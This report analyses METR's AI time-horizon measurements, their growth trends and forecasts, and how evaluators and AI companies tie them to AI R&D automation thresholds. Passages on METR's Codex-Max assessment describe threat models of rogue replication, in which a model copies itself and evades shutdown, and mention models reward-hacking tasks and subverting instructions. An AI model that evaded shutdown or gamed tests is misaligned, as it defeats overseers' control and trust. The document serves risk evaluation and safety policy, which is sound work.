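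Kwa and colleagues tested how much measurement error could move their warning date, which is when a model with a one-month horizon would arrive. For each source of error, they made 10,000 random changes to the data and recalculated the date each time. They resampled the tasks, the agents' runs and the models. They tried ten combinations of settings for weighting the tasks and fitting the success curves. They also multiplied each task's human time by a random factor, drawn from the scatter observed in baseliners' times, to represent noise in the human times.

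The central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide, from mid-2028 to mid-2030. (The paper's introduction gives mid-2031 as the end, which doesn't match the stated width.) Extrapolating the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 instead put about half the probability in late 2026 or 2027. The paper expressed little confidence in this version because it used only seven frontier models.

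The main interval is narrow partly because Kwa and colleagues added independent noise to the human times, which largely averages out over 170 tasks. A bias that made every task's time 2.3 times too long would not average out, and by the warning-date rule it would move the date by about eight months at a 207-day doubling time. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that systematic biases and different methods could matter more than anything they varied.

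The warning date also depends on where the extrapolation starts. The newest model in the study, o3, lay significantly above the fitted line. Applying the warning-date rule to o3's own horizon of 110 minutes gives 6.5 doublings, or 3.7 years from its release in April 2025, so a one-month horizon would arrive around the end of 2028. Starting from the fitted line gives a date about half a year later, because this assumes that o3's lead is temporary. If o3 was an early sign of faster growth, a one-month horizon would arrive even before the end of 2028.

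The analysis leaves out future changes in the trend and the possibility that results on METR's tasks don't carry over to real work. Kwa and colleagues say these account for most of their uncertainty. The two-year interval therefore shows how precisely they could extend the existing line, and shouldn't be read as an 80% chance that the model arrives in those years. The warning date based on the figures from November 2026 falls most of a year before the interval begins.

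### Releases come in jumps

The fitted line rises steadily, but the frontier advances only when a developer releases a better model. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra notes that Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. That increase is 1.26 doublings. At a doubling time of four months, Opus 4.6 would have had a horizon of less than eight hours, and the frontier would have taken another two and a half months to reach 12.

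Suppose a developer had set a threshold at ten hours when Opus 4.5 came out. The rule would have given it four months of warning, or seven at the slower long-run rate, but the next release, Opus 4.6, would have crossed the threshold after two and a half months and exceeded it by 20%. The kind of buffer that Karnofsky recommends would have to be large to cover a jump of this size. If the threshold had been 12 hours and the developer had planned to act once a model reached half of that, Opus 4.5 would not have triggered any action, and Opus 4.6 would have reached the full threshold.

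Some of this jump may be measurement error. Alexander Barry's lower estimate for Opus 4.6, which uses only METR's private tasks, would put the model close to the trend. Because planners can't count on recognizing measurement error in time, a buffer has to allow for it as well as for real jumps.

### Developers have the models first

METR's chart places each model at its public release, but the developer has the model earlier and can use it internally. If the delay between the two is always L months, every point on the chart is L months too late as a record of what developers have. The doubling time is unaffected, because the whole line shifts sideways, but the real notice is shorter:

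months until a developer has the model = D × log₂(H* / H₀) − L

Here H₀ is the best public model's horizon. With a three-month delay, the 9.5-month warning from November 2026 shrinks to 6.5 months. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis with estimated training dates instead of release dates and report that their results were largely unchanged. This supports the slope, but a constant delay would still make the date earlier by the full length of the delay.

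There is little public evidence about how long the delay is. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum commenter dprkay (2026) compared two of the unreleased models in METR's assessment of Anthropic with the public models that shared their dates on METR's chart. The gaps in capability amounted to about three weeks of progress. This is weak evidence about the delay because dprkay assumes that each pair came from the same pretrained model, and because a gap between two versions of a model doesn't show how long Anthropic had either one before release.

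Outsiders also have to wait for the measurement, because METR publishes a horizon only after the model is public. METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. Developers can avoid most of this delay by testing their own models during training, but governments and other companies that rely on the public chart cannot.

The delay matters most for AI R&D automation, because a developer can automate its research with a model it never releases. It also matters more as progress speeds up. If a developer holds a model for three months before release, its internal horizon is about 1.4 times the public one when horizons double every 207 days, and about 1.8 times when they double every 3.6 months.

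## Whether the growth stays exponential, and how past extrapolations fared

The warning-date rule assumes that horizons will keep doubling at a constant rate. A simple argument supports this assumption, but growth could level off, slow down along with spending on computing power, or speed up as AI does more of the research. Enough time has passed since 2025 to check some of the early forecasts.

### Why horizons might grow exponentially

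Suppose a task is a chain of n steps, and an agent fails if it gets any step wrong. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the agent finishes with probability (1 − ε)^n. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, set this equal to the required success rate q and solve for the length:

n = log q / log(1 − ε) ≈ −log q / ε

An agent that gets 1% of steps wrong has even odds of finishing a 69-step task. At a 0.5% error rate, it has the same odds on a 138-step task. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, however low the error rate already is. Error typically falls as a power law in the computing power used for training. Developers have increased that computing power exponentially, so error should fall exponentially over time and the horizon should grow exponentially.

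Exponential growth in the horizon can look like a slowdown on a benchmark of fixed-length tasks. In this model, an agent with a one-hour horizon completes half of all one-hour tasks. It completes 71% of them when its horizon reaches two hours, 84% at four hours and 92% at eight. The gains shrink even though the horizon doubles each time, so flattening benchmark scores are poor evidence that horizons will level off.

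The chain model doesn't fit METR's data very well, though. If steps failed independently, an agent would have similar success rates on all tasks of the same length. But on many two-hour tasks, GPT-5 either succeeded on every attempt or failed on every attempt, so its failures depended heavily on what the task was.

The speed of the growth is also hard to explain. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that, under the usual scaling law for pretraining, halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, found that OpenAI's compute grew about as fast as its models' horizons, and they estimate that better algorithms multiplied effective compute by another 3.5 a year. Together, these gains amount to only about four times as much effective compute in the seven months it took horizons to double.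 Something else must have helped, such as training models to reason or to catch their own mistakes.

Exponential growth is unsurprising under the chain model, but it isn't guaranteed to continue. If the error rate stopped falling at 0.1%, the horizon would stop growing at about 700 steps.

### A curve that levels off

METR fitted exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves to the task horizons of models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fit much better. METR also rejects a logistic curve, or sigmoid, which starts out exponential and then flattens, because it has seen no sign of slowing. Fitting a sigmoid to the early part alone can produce very different ceilings from small differences in the data.

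*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that growth may already have begun to slow. The paper fits a sigmoid to the task horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, falls on June 6, 2025. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

This comparison is biased toward the sigmoid because Ge and colleagues fit their curve to minimize errors in the horizon itself, while METR's fit minimizes errors in its logarithm. When errors are measured in the horizon rather than its logarithm, a 10% miss on GPT-5 counts for far more than a hundredfold miss on GPT-2. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested the curve only on the data used to fit it.

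Later models allow a better test of the sigmoid. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizons of 92 minutes for o3 and 110 minutes for Grok 4, which were released on either side of the inflection point. The ceiling must therefore be between three and four hours. In December 2025, METR measured Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on the same suite at four hours and 49 minutes, which is above that ceiling.

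Ge and colleagues also proposed a more complex model, which multiplies a base model's ability by the benefit of reasoning and gives each its own sigmoid. They estimated that base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that the benefit of reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. This forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened. Horizons had already exceeded both curves by February 2026, when Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Doubling every seven months from o3 gives only about five hours for that month.

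Ge and colleagues did not intend either curve as a rigorous forecast, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. More broadly, they argue that a series of technologies, each of which levels off, can look like one exponential as long as new ones keep arriving. In their mathematical model, growth slows as each technology matures unless another replaces it. Horizons have instead grown faster, but that does not show where the next breakthrough will come from.

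### Slower growth if compute slows

Whitfill and colleagues considered what would happen if developers could no longer increase compute at the same pace. In their model, a horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and algorithms improve as developers spend more compute on experiments. Both compute and horizons had grown at steady exponential rates, which leads to a simple rule:

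future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

If compute grows half as fast, so does the horizon.

A test of the model compared different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of language models, because the members of each family share the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line, with a similar slope across families and benchmarks. The line leveled off a little at the top. Many of the horizons were inferred from benchmark scores instead of measured.

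They then applied the rule to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. The slowdown delays a one-month horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033, and one at 80% success by seven years. Delays are greater for longer horizons because more of the growth has to happen after the slowdown.

Progress since then has made this delay less relevant to the one-month threshold. With warning dates between September 2027 and June 2028, a slowdown in 2028 would come too late to make much difference. But if compute growth halved now and the rule held, the 9.5-month warning would become 19 months.

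But the rule linking horizon growth to compute growth looks weaker than it did. Horizons have recently doubled about twice as fast as their long-run rate. Under the rule, compute growth should have roughly doubled too, but Whitfill and colleagues' data for OpenAI show compute growing at an approximately constant rate through 2025.

The model also assumes that research labor does not limit algorithmic progress. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems that do research improve AI faster and faster without more compute. If such a singularity is likely, the model is likely to fail when a warning matters most.

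### Has growth already sped up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves on four measures of AI capability. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earlier data, checked its predictions for later models, then added one more data point and repeated this. It judged the curves mainly by how accurately they predicted the next six months.

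Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: METR's horizons (on a logarithmic scale), the Epoch Capabilities Index and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Overall, a pair of straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, a single straight line fit best. WeirdML allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

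A pair of straight lines means that exponential growth sped up once and then continued at a new constant rate. Growth that keeps speeding up would eventually look very different, but several curves of that kind also did well on individual measures. Epoch AI could not determine a precise rate. The three accelerating measures consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and developers can easily train models by trial and error. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

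Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Horizons should therefore have grown unusually fast across that range and slowed afterwards. But they crossed 30 minutes around the end of 2024 and kept growing quickly, which makes the acceleration more striking.

### Faster than exponential growth

Growth is faster than exponential if each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first takes D months and each later one takes a fraction r of the time before it, k doublings take

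D × (1 − r^k) / (1 − r) months

As k increases, this total approaches D / (1 − r), so the horizon becomes infinite on a finite date. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, that date is three years away.

The dates for nearer thresholds would move much less. A 27-hour horizon would grow to a month in 8.7 months instead of 9.5, and to a 2,000-hour working year in about 17 months instead of 22. A developer preparing for a one-month horizon can mostly ignore this amount of acceleration.

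A better-known reason to expect acceleration is that AI can help build better AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided the main evidence that this has begun. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project conclude from METR's estimates that Anthropic is making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI. They calculate that this speedup is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the project's scenario in which AI takes over AI research. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

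The disagreement is over whether the speedup will compound. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if it does, a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious. He thinks better models have clearly increased useful research labor, and that a doubling of the pace rules out the strongest claims that a compute shortage would hold research back. But he still finds it plausible that compute will become the bottleneck later, because researchers need it for experiments and some algorithmic improvements may appear only in larger training runs. Part of the recent speedup may also have come from a period when progress was easier, as developers learned to use reinforcement learning.

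If Davidson is right about the bottleneck, something like Whitfill and colleagues' rule could apply again after a period of rapid growth. Extrapolating from a single doubling time would then give warning dates that are too late for the nearest thresholds and possibly too early for more distant ones.

### How the 2025 trends fared

The table extends two trends from the study by Kwa and colleagues: horizons doubling every seven months since 2019, and doubling faster, around every four months, in 2024 and 2025. Both projections start from o3's horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025.

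| Model and date | 7-month doubling | 4-month doubling | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2.7 h | 3.5 h | 2.3 h (TH1) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 3.8 h | 6.5 h | 4.8 h (TH1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4.8 h | 9.8 h | 12 h (TH1.1) |
| Best public models, November 2026 | 12 h | 51 h | 27 h (TH2) |

In November 2026, METR's figure was 2.2 times the slower projection and about half the faster one. Extrapolating the seven-month trend in April 2025 would have put a 27-hour horizon in July 2027, eight months late. The four-month trend would have put it in August 2026, three to four months early. For a developer that needs time to prepare, a late warning is more dangerous than an early one.

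The starting point makes some difference. With METR's other figure for o3, 92 minutes, every projection would be about a sixth lower.

The change of task suite is a bigger problem. Taken at face value, the last two rows show horizons doubling about every eight months between February and November 2026, but Kinniment and colleagues report a doubling time of 3.6 months. Growth may have slowed during the year, the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 may have been too high, or TH2 may give shorter horizons than TH1.1 for the same model. If the starting point for Opus 4.6 is instead five hours and 20 minutes, the lowest of Alexander Barry's estimates, the doubling time falls to about four months.

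If the 12-hour estimate was right and horizons doubled every 3.6 months afterwards, November's best models would have had a horizon of about 74 hours on TH1.1, well above even the four-month projection. If TH2 instead lengthened horizons by 55%, as TH1.1 did for GPT-5, the equivalent on the old suite would be about 17 hours. The seven-month trend is too slow in either case, but the data do not show whether a four-month doubling time was too fast.

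### How forecasters fared

METR staff answered an informal poll in late 2025, when the longest published horizon was two hours and 42 minutes. On average, they gave a 68% chance that the best measured horizon would exceed 16 hours by the end of 2026, and a 29% chance that it would exceed 32 hours. Only 12 people answered the 16-hour question and 10 answered the 32-hour one. Both forecasts were conditional on METR still reporting a comparable measure, which respondents thought was about 60% likely.

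The poll implied a median a little above 20 hours. METR's figure in November was 27 hours, past the 16-hour mark but short of 32, which it would reach within a month at the recent rate. The forecast was good, especially since it required horizons to grow faster than the seven-month trend, but one result is weak evidence that the probabilities were well calibrated.

On January 14, 2026, Cotra made a similar prediction for the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. She started from Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised that estimate because growth might have sped up.

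METR then measured Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra wrote that her forecast had been much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. She did not take the 12-hour figure literally, but she found it implausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such rapid progress. She also pointed to agents that had written a C compiler and ported a large game. Both were well-specified projects that might take a person weeks or months.

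Her January median was much closer to METR's November figure than her March guess, which was nearly four times too high. Going from 12 hours to 100 by the end of December would have required a doubling about every three and a half months, almost exactly the rate METR later reported. If she was mistaken, it may have been about the level rather than the growth rate. She was also predicting performance on tasks like those in METR's old suite, so the result on TH2 doesn't settle whether she was right.

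*AI 2027* did worse on horizons. A reader commenting on tdo's post noted that the scenario's faster-than-exponential curve projected a four-hour horizon at 80% success by the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon in August was 25 minutes, so reaching four hours would have taken more than three doublings in under five months. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Opus 4.5, released that November, a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours. If its success curve had the average slope of METR's curves, its 80% horizon would be about an hour, a quarter of the scenario's projection. Another reader pointed out that *AI 2027* had also forecast a score of 85% by the end of August on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, when the best score was about 75%.

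In Naam's comparison for 2026, *AI 2027*'s horizons at 80% success were 111 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 114 times as long as those in Google's. The extrapolated METR horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. *AI 2027*'s horizons were therefore about three times too long even by the standard of METR's tasks. The comparison leaves out Anthropic, whose models had the longest horizons METR measured in the first half of 2026.

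*AI 2027* overestimated horizons, but Lifland and colleagues think AI is speeding up research earlier than it predicted. If both are true, AI can substantially accelerate research at a shorter horizon than the scenario assumed. A developer that waited for a particular horizon before preparing for AI R&D automation could be too late, even if it had forecast the horizon correctly.

### Tasks that take many weeks

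Even a correct forecast of a very long horizon may be hard to interpret if, as Cotra suspects, most long software projects are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. A mathematician's year of work on one conjecture before making a breakthrough may be an exception.

If agents could divide projects perfectly, their horizon might jump from a few weeks to several years with only a small improvement in ability. Cotra doubts they could divide projects that well, but agents are cheaper and more patient than people, and could do far more planning and record-keeping than a human team would tolerate. Their success on long projects would then depend both on how well they coordinate and on how long one agent can work without making a fatal mistake.

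Cotra wonders whether the idea of a time horizon starts to break down at multiple weeks of work, which could affect the one-month threshold. In November 2026, the best public models were less than two doublings from a horizon of 80 hours, or two working weeks. A straight line may describe the trend well up to that point but give little guidance about what agents can do beyond it.

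## How evaluators and companies have tied horizons to autonomy commitments

The trend gives a warning date only once someone has decided what task horizon is dangerous. Kwa and colleagues chose one working month, but they were making a forecast rather than judging a particular model. METR had to judge particular models in 2025, when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

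### METR's 20-hour ceiling

In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR considered two threats. One was AI R&D automation, in which AI speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold or otherwise sets off a rapid intelligence explosion. The other was rogue replication, in which a model copies itself and evades attempts to shut it down. Because either could happen inside a company before it releases the model, METR tried to estimate an upper limit on how capable OpenAI's models might be six months later.

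In its earlier assessment of GPT-5, METR had concluded that further incremental development was unlikely to lead to either threat. "Incremental" meant an improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. This definition was partly circular, since it assumed a limit on the improvement METR was trying to assess. For Codex-Max, METR switched to a fixed period.

It measured a 50% horizon of two hours and 42 minutes for Codex-Max, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to five hours and 50 minutes. It then extrapolated in three steps:

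1. It resampled its data many times, each time estimating both Codex-Max's horizon and the growth rate of OpenAI's models.
2. It extended each estimate into the future, starting 60 days early in case OpenAI had already been using a similar model internally.
3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the results.

METR's worst case for April 2026 was a horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes. With the 60-day head start, April was about seven months of progress away. Starting from the central estimate, the horizon would then be about five and a half hours if it doubled every seven months, or nine hours if it doubled every four. METR's figure is higher because it allows for errors in the present horizon and in the growth rate.

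METR thought most reasonable extrapolations would stay below 20 hours, and judged that even a 20-hour horizon was too short for either threat. A tenfold speedup would require almost complete automation of engineering. If checking and correcting an agent's code takes a tenth as long as writing it by hand, the speedup can't exceed tenfold, even if the agent writes instantly. Agents with a 20-hour horizon would still fail about half of tasks that long, such as rebuilding a Flash game by interacting with it, so people would have to keep checking their work. METR also expected the 80% horizon to be only about a quarter as long.

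Replication also requires reliability, because an agent would have to carry out complicated operations while police and fraud investigators tried to stop it. METR expected agents to do worse in real settings than on its tasks, so it treated the measured horizon as a rough upper limit on real ability.

These arguments make 20 hours a plausible safe level, but METR did not say in this report whether the danger would start at 30 hours or 300. Codex-Max was 2.9 doublings below the 20-hour ceiling, and the worst case for April was about 0.6 doublings below it, but nobody could calculate how far either was from a dangerous level.

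METR also had few tasks that could show whether a model had reached 20 hours. It built a hypothetical agent that matched the best model tested on each task, and this agent's horizon was only about ten hours, or 15.5 with some faulty tasks removed. METR estimated that two of its tasks would take a programmer more than 20 hours. Codex-Max and an earlier version of it failed all five attempts at each, with one partial success. Those failures are better evidence than the fitted curve that the model was below the ceiling, but they come from only two tasks.

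Other checks raised the estimate, but not to the ceiling. Counting successful reward hacks as passes raised the horizon to about three hours and 50 minutes. Removing seven faulty tasks as well raised it to five and a quarter hours, with an upper bound of 17.4 hours.

METR also relied on unverified statements from OpenAI that the company had not suppressed relevant capabilities, that METR's results fit the trend in training compute, and that the company had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report, though METR says it changed no conclusions because of their review. OpenAI separately judged that Codex-Max did not reach the High level for AI self-improvement under its own policy.

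### How long the ceiling lasted

In February 2026, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, close to the worst case it had calculated for OpenAI in April 2026. The forecast covered a different company and used an older task suite, so this result doesn't refute it. But the result shows that it is dangerous to conclude from one developer's trend that the next six months are safe, because a competitor can be further along.

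By November 2026, public models had a horizon of 27 hours. Even allowing for the change of suite, METR could no longer use the same argument for the newest models. It would have to defend a higher ceiling or find another kind of evidence.

There are few precedents for either. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists 11 reports from September 2024 to November 2025, eight of them produced with developers. The last two covered GPT-5 and Codex-Max. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the GPT-5 assessment was a big step forward in judging the risk from near-future models. METR then planned to assess whole companies periodically, using extrapolation alongside capability tests, real-world impacts and information from the companies.

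### What company policies measure

Under its original 2023 policy, Anthropic tested models for autonomy against "tasks taking an expert 2-8 hours", according to its review of the policy's first year. That range would have been a poor marker of danger. GPT-5's 50% horizon was within it in August 2025, when METR still considered both threats unlikely, and Opus 4.6's was beyond it six months later.

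According to the same review, Anthropic's policy called for a safety buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale, but the company found that its techniques could not produce the confident forecasts this required. It relied on rough forecasts instead and wrote that quantitative ones might become necessary later.

By March 2025, Anthropic had two thresholds for AI research: full automation of entry-level research work, and a dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling. In February 2026, it decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the first, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like.

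Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses the AI R&D threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. A forecast of the rate of progress can therefore trigger the threshold, but the definition includes no time horizon.

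OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 does not use a horizon as a trigger either. A model reaches its High level for AI self-improvement if it helps every OpenAI researcher about as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would. A model reaches the Critical level if it can fully automate AI research, and the fivefold speedup described earlier is one indicator of this. The framework lists long-range autonomy, the category closest to a time horizon, among areas for further research that have no such thresholds. The High and Critical levels depend on what a model can do or has done, so a horizon forecast might prompt OpenAI to prepare but would not place a model at either level.

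Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 sets one level for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and another for AI that can automate the work of any team at Google trying to improve AI, at a comparable cost. Time horizons could be evidence that AI has reached the second level, but the framework doesn't define that level by a number of hours.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories to assess risks including loss of control. Under the code, companies also set their own risk tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have already reached. They could base that estimate on the horizon trend, but the code does not require them to, and the estimate is mainly a planning tool.

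None of these policies would stop a release because a model had reached a horizon of 20 or 167 hours. Horizons influence the policies indirectly, when staff and outsiders take them as evidence that a threshold is close. For example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's horizons as outside evidence that AI progress is accelerating, alongside the company's own figure that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

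### How Anthropic came to cross its threshold

Anthropic defines doubled progress as achieving in one year what would take two years at the baseline rate. Its example uses effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. If each normally grows threefold in a year, effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

To meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest such rate it has observed over at least three generations of models. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because research also depends on computing power.

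METR reviewed two of Anthropic's attempts to show that it remained below the threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes how Anthropic relied on research tests, internal monitoring for acceleration and a staff survey for its February 2026 risk report. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that calibrated answers about AI's effect on productivity are hard to get.

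In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it below a doubling. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public claim to be below a doubling therefore depended on a difference of a few percent, and the estimate was far too rough to support a distinction that fine.

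METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed what METR calls the early warning threshold. This combination of views is reasonable because an early warning threshold should be crossed before catastrophe is likely.

The review accompanied METR's larger assessment of November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), about two and a half full-time-equivalent METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and held about 15 interviews. They compared the current pace of model improvement with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, using AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

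| Estimate of Anthropic's acceleration | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI, before METR added the latest internal models | about 1.7 |
| AECI with those models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| AECI under other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9 |
| The same kind of estimate with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

In the first figure, which Mowshowitz takes from an earlier Anthropic system card, the internal models make it much harder to believe that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue this.

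METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably contributed more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Readers can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that the redactions mattered. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

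Anthropic's position changed within days. In a stock-market filing the week of METR's assessment, it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought from the public evidence that Anthropic had already crossed it. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, but based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

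The word "expect" mattered here because the estimates in the table fall on both sides of two, and several more months of data might not have settled which side was right. A policy that required an observed doubling would have let Anthropic wait. Under its actual policy, the company could accept that the next models would probably cross the threshold even if the current ones had not.

Crossing the threshold does not automatically halt anything. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if capabilities far outstripped safety research. The current policy instead sets out plans for stronger security, comprehensive logs of AI development, alignment assessments and externally reviewed risk reports. It also recommends stricter protections for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not promise to meet those on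 its own. The threshold is therefore a weaker constraint than the if-then commitments of 2023, though it is the clearest case so far of a company acting on a forecast of autonomous capability.

A gate based on training compute would be easier to check, but it would miss much of this progress. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier that better algorithms had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, so a gate set at that level would not have applied to them.

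### Measuring the speedup instead of the horizon

The speed of research is a more direct measure of the danger than task length. A company wants to know whether AI is accelerating AI progress, and inferring this from a 27-hour horizon requires a further argument about what such an agent contributes. But the speedup becomes visible only after staff have used the models for months, and the developer holds nearly all the data. METR can measure a public model's horizon in a week or two without asking the company for its records.

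Direct measurement also has biases. The obvious method is a randomized trial in which developers do some tasks with AI and some without. METR (2026) found that developers had started to keep certain tasks out of its trial. One said he or she avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without, because doing it without AI would be so painful. Leaving out these tasks will make the trial underestimate the benefit of AI, and developers will leave out more of them as AI improves.

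In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend that companies track metrics including how researchers spend their time, how spending divides between labor and computing power, and how often AI systems subvert their instructions. They treat capability tests as leading indicators, because a test can show that a model could automate research before anyone uses it that way. But current tests concentrate on software engineering and measure little of the ability to choose which ideas to pursue. Some of the better metrics are commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could share them confidentially with auditors or governments.

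Cotra's analysis of the Anthropic figures gives a rough way to connect the two kinds of measurement. Suppose overall progress has doubled while compute has grown at its usual rate. Algorithms must then be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times, because they are only one of the two sources of progress. Researchers also need compute for their experiments. In a simple model where labor and compute matter equally,

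rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labor × experiment compute)

With compute fixed, labor must grow by the square of the acceleration, so making progress two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labor. Cotra raises this to around ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. She considers this estimate very uncertain, but Anthropic staff informally report a similar speedup of about 12 times.

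METR's Codex-Max report also set its threshold for AI R&D automation at a tenfold speedup of researchers. If Cotra is right, Anthropic reached roughly that level when public models had a horizon of 27 hours. Anthropic's internal models may have been further ahead, and with a three-month lead at the recent growth rate, their horizon would have been about 48 hours. METR's threshold would then correspond to a horizon between half a doubling and one and a half doublings above the ceiling that METR had considered safe a year earlier, and far below the one-month horizon that Kwa and colleagues used.

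This single calibration is rough because it depends on a simplified model of research, on an acceleration that might be a factor of 1.3 or 3 instead of 2, and on horizons from a new task suite. It is still a better basis for choosing a number of hours than a list of difficult tasks, because it compares a horizon with something that happened. It also suggests that a developer could use a fairly low horizon, such as 20 hours, as the signal to start measuring its research speed, which is slow and intrusive work, and then base its decision about safeguards on that measurement. Waiting for a one-month horizon would probably have meant starting too late.

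### Whether the scores measure how capable a model is

A more basic objection to attaching a threshold to any of these numbers is that test scores can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the measured horizon grew by about seven hours, more than all earlier models had gained in total. On a logarithmic scale, the same increase was a little over one doubling, about the size of many earlier increases. The test results don't determine which scale reflects capability.

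Combining many benchmarks doesn't solve the problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates a model's ability from its benchmark scores using an assumed curve that relates the two. A different curve could fit the scores about as well but change the estimated gaps between models. Benchmark designers also choose questions that separate the models available at the time. If they change how they choose questions, progress can seem to speed up on several measures at once, so agreement between the index and METR's time horizons is weaker confirmation than it looks.

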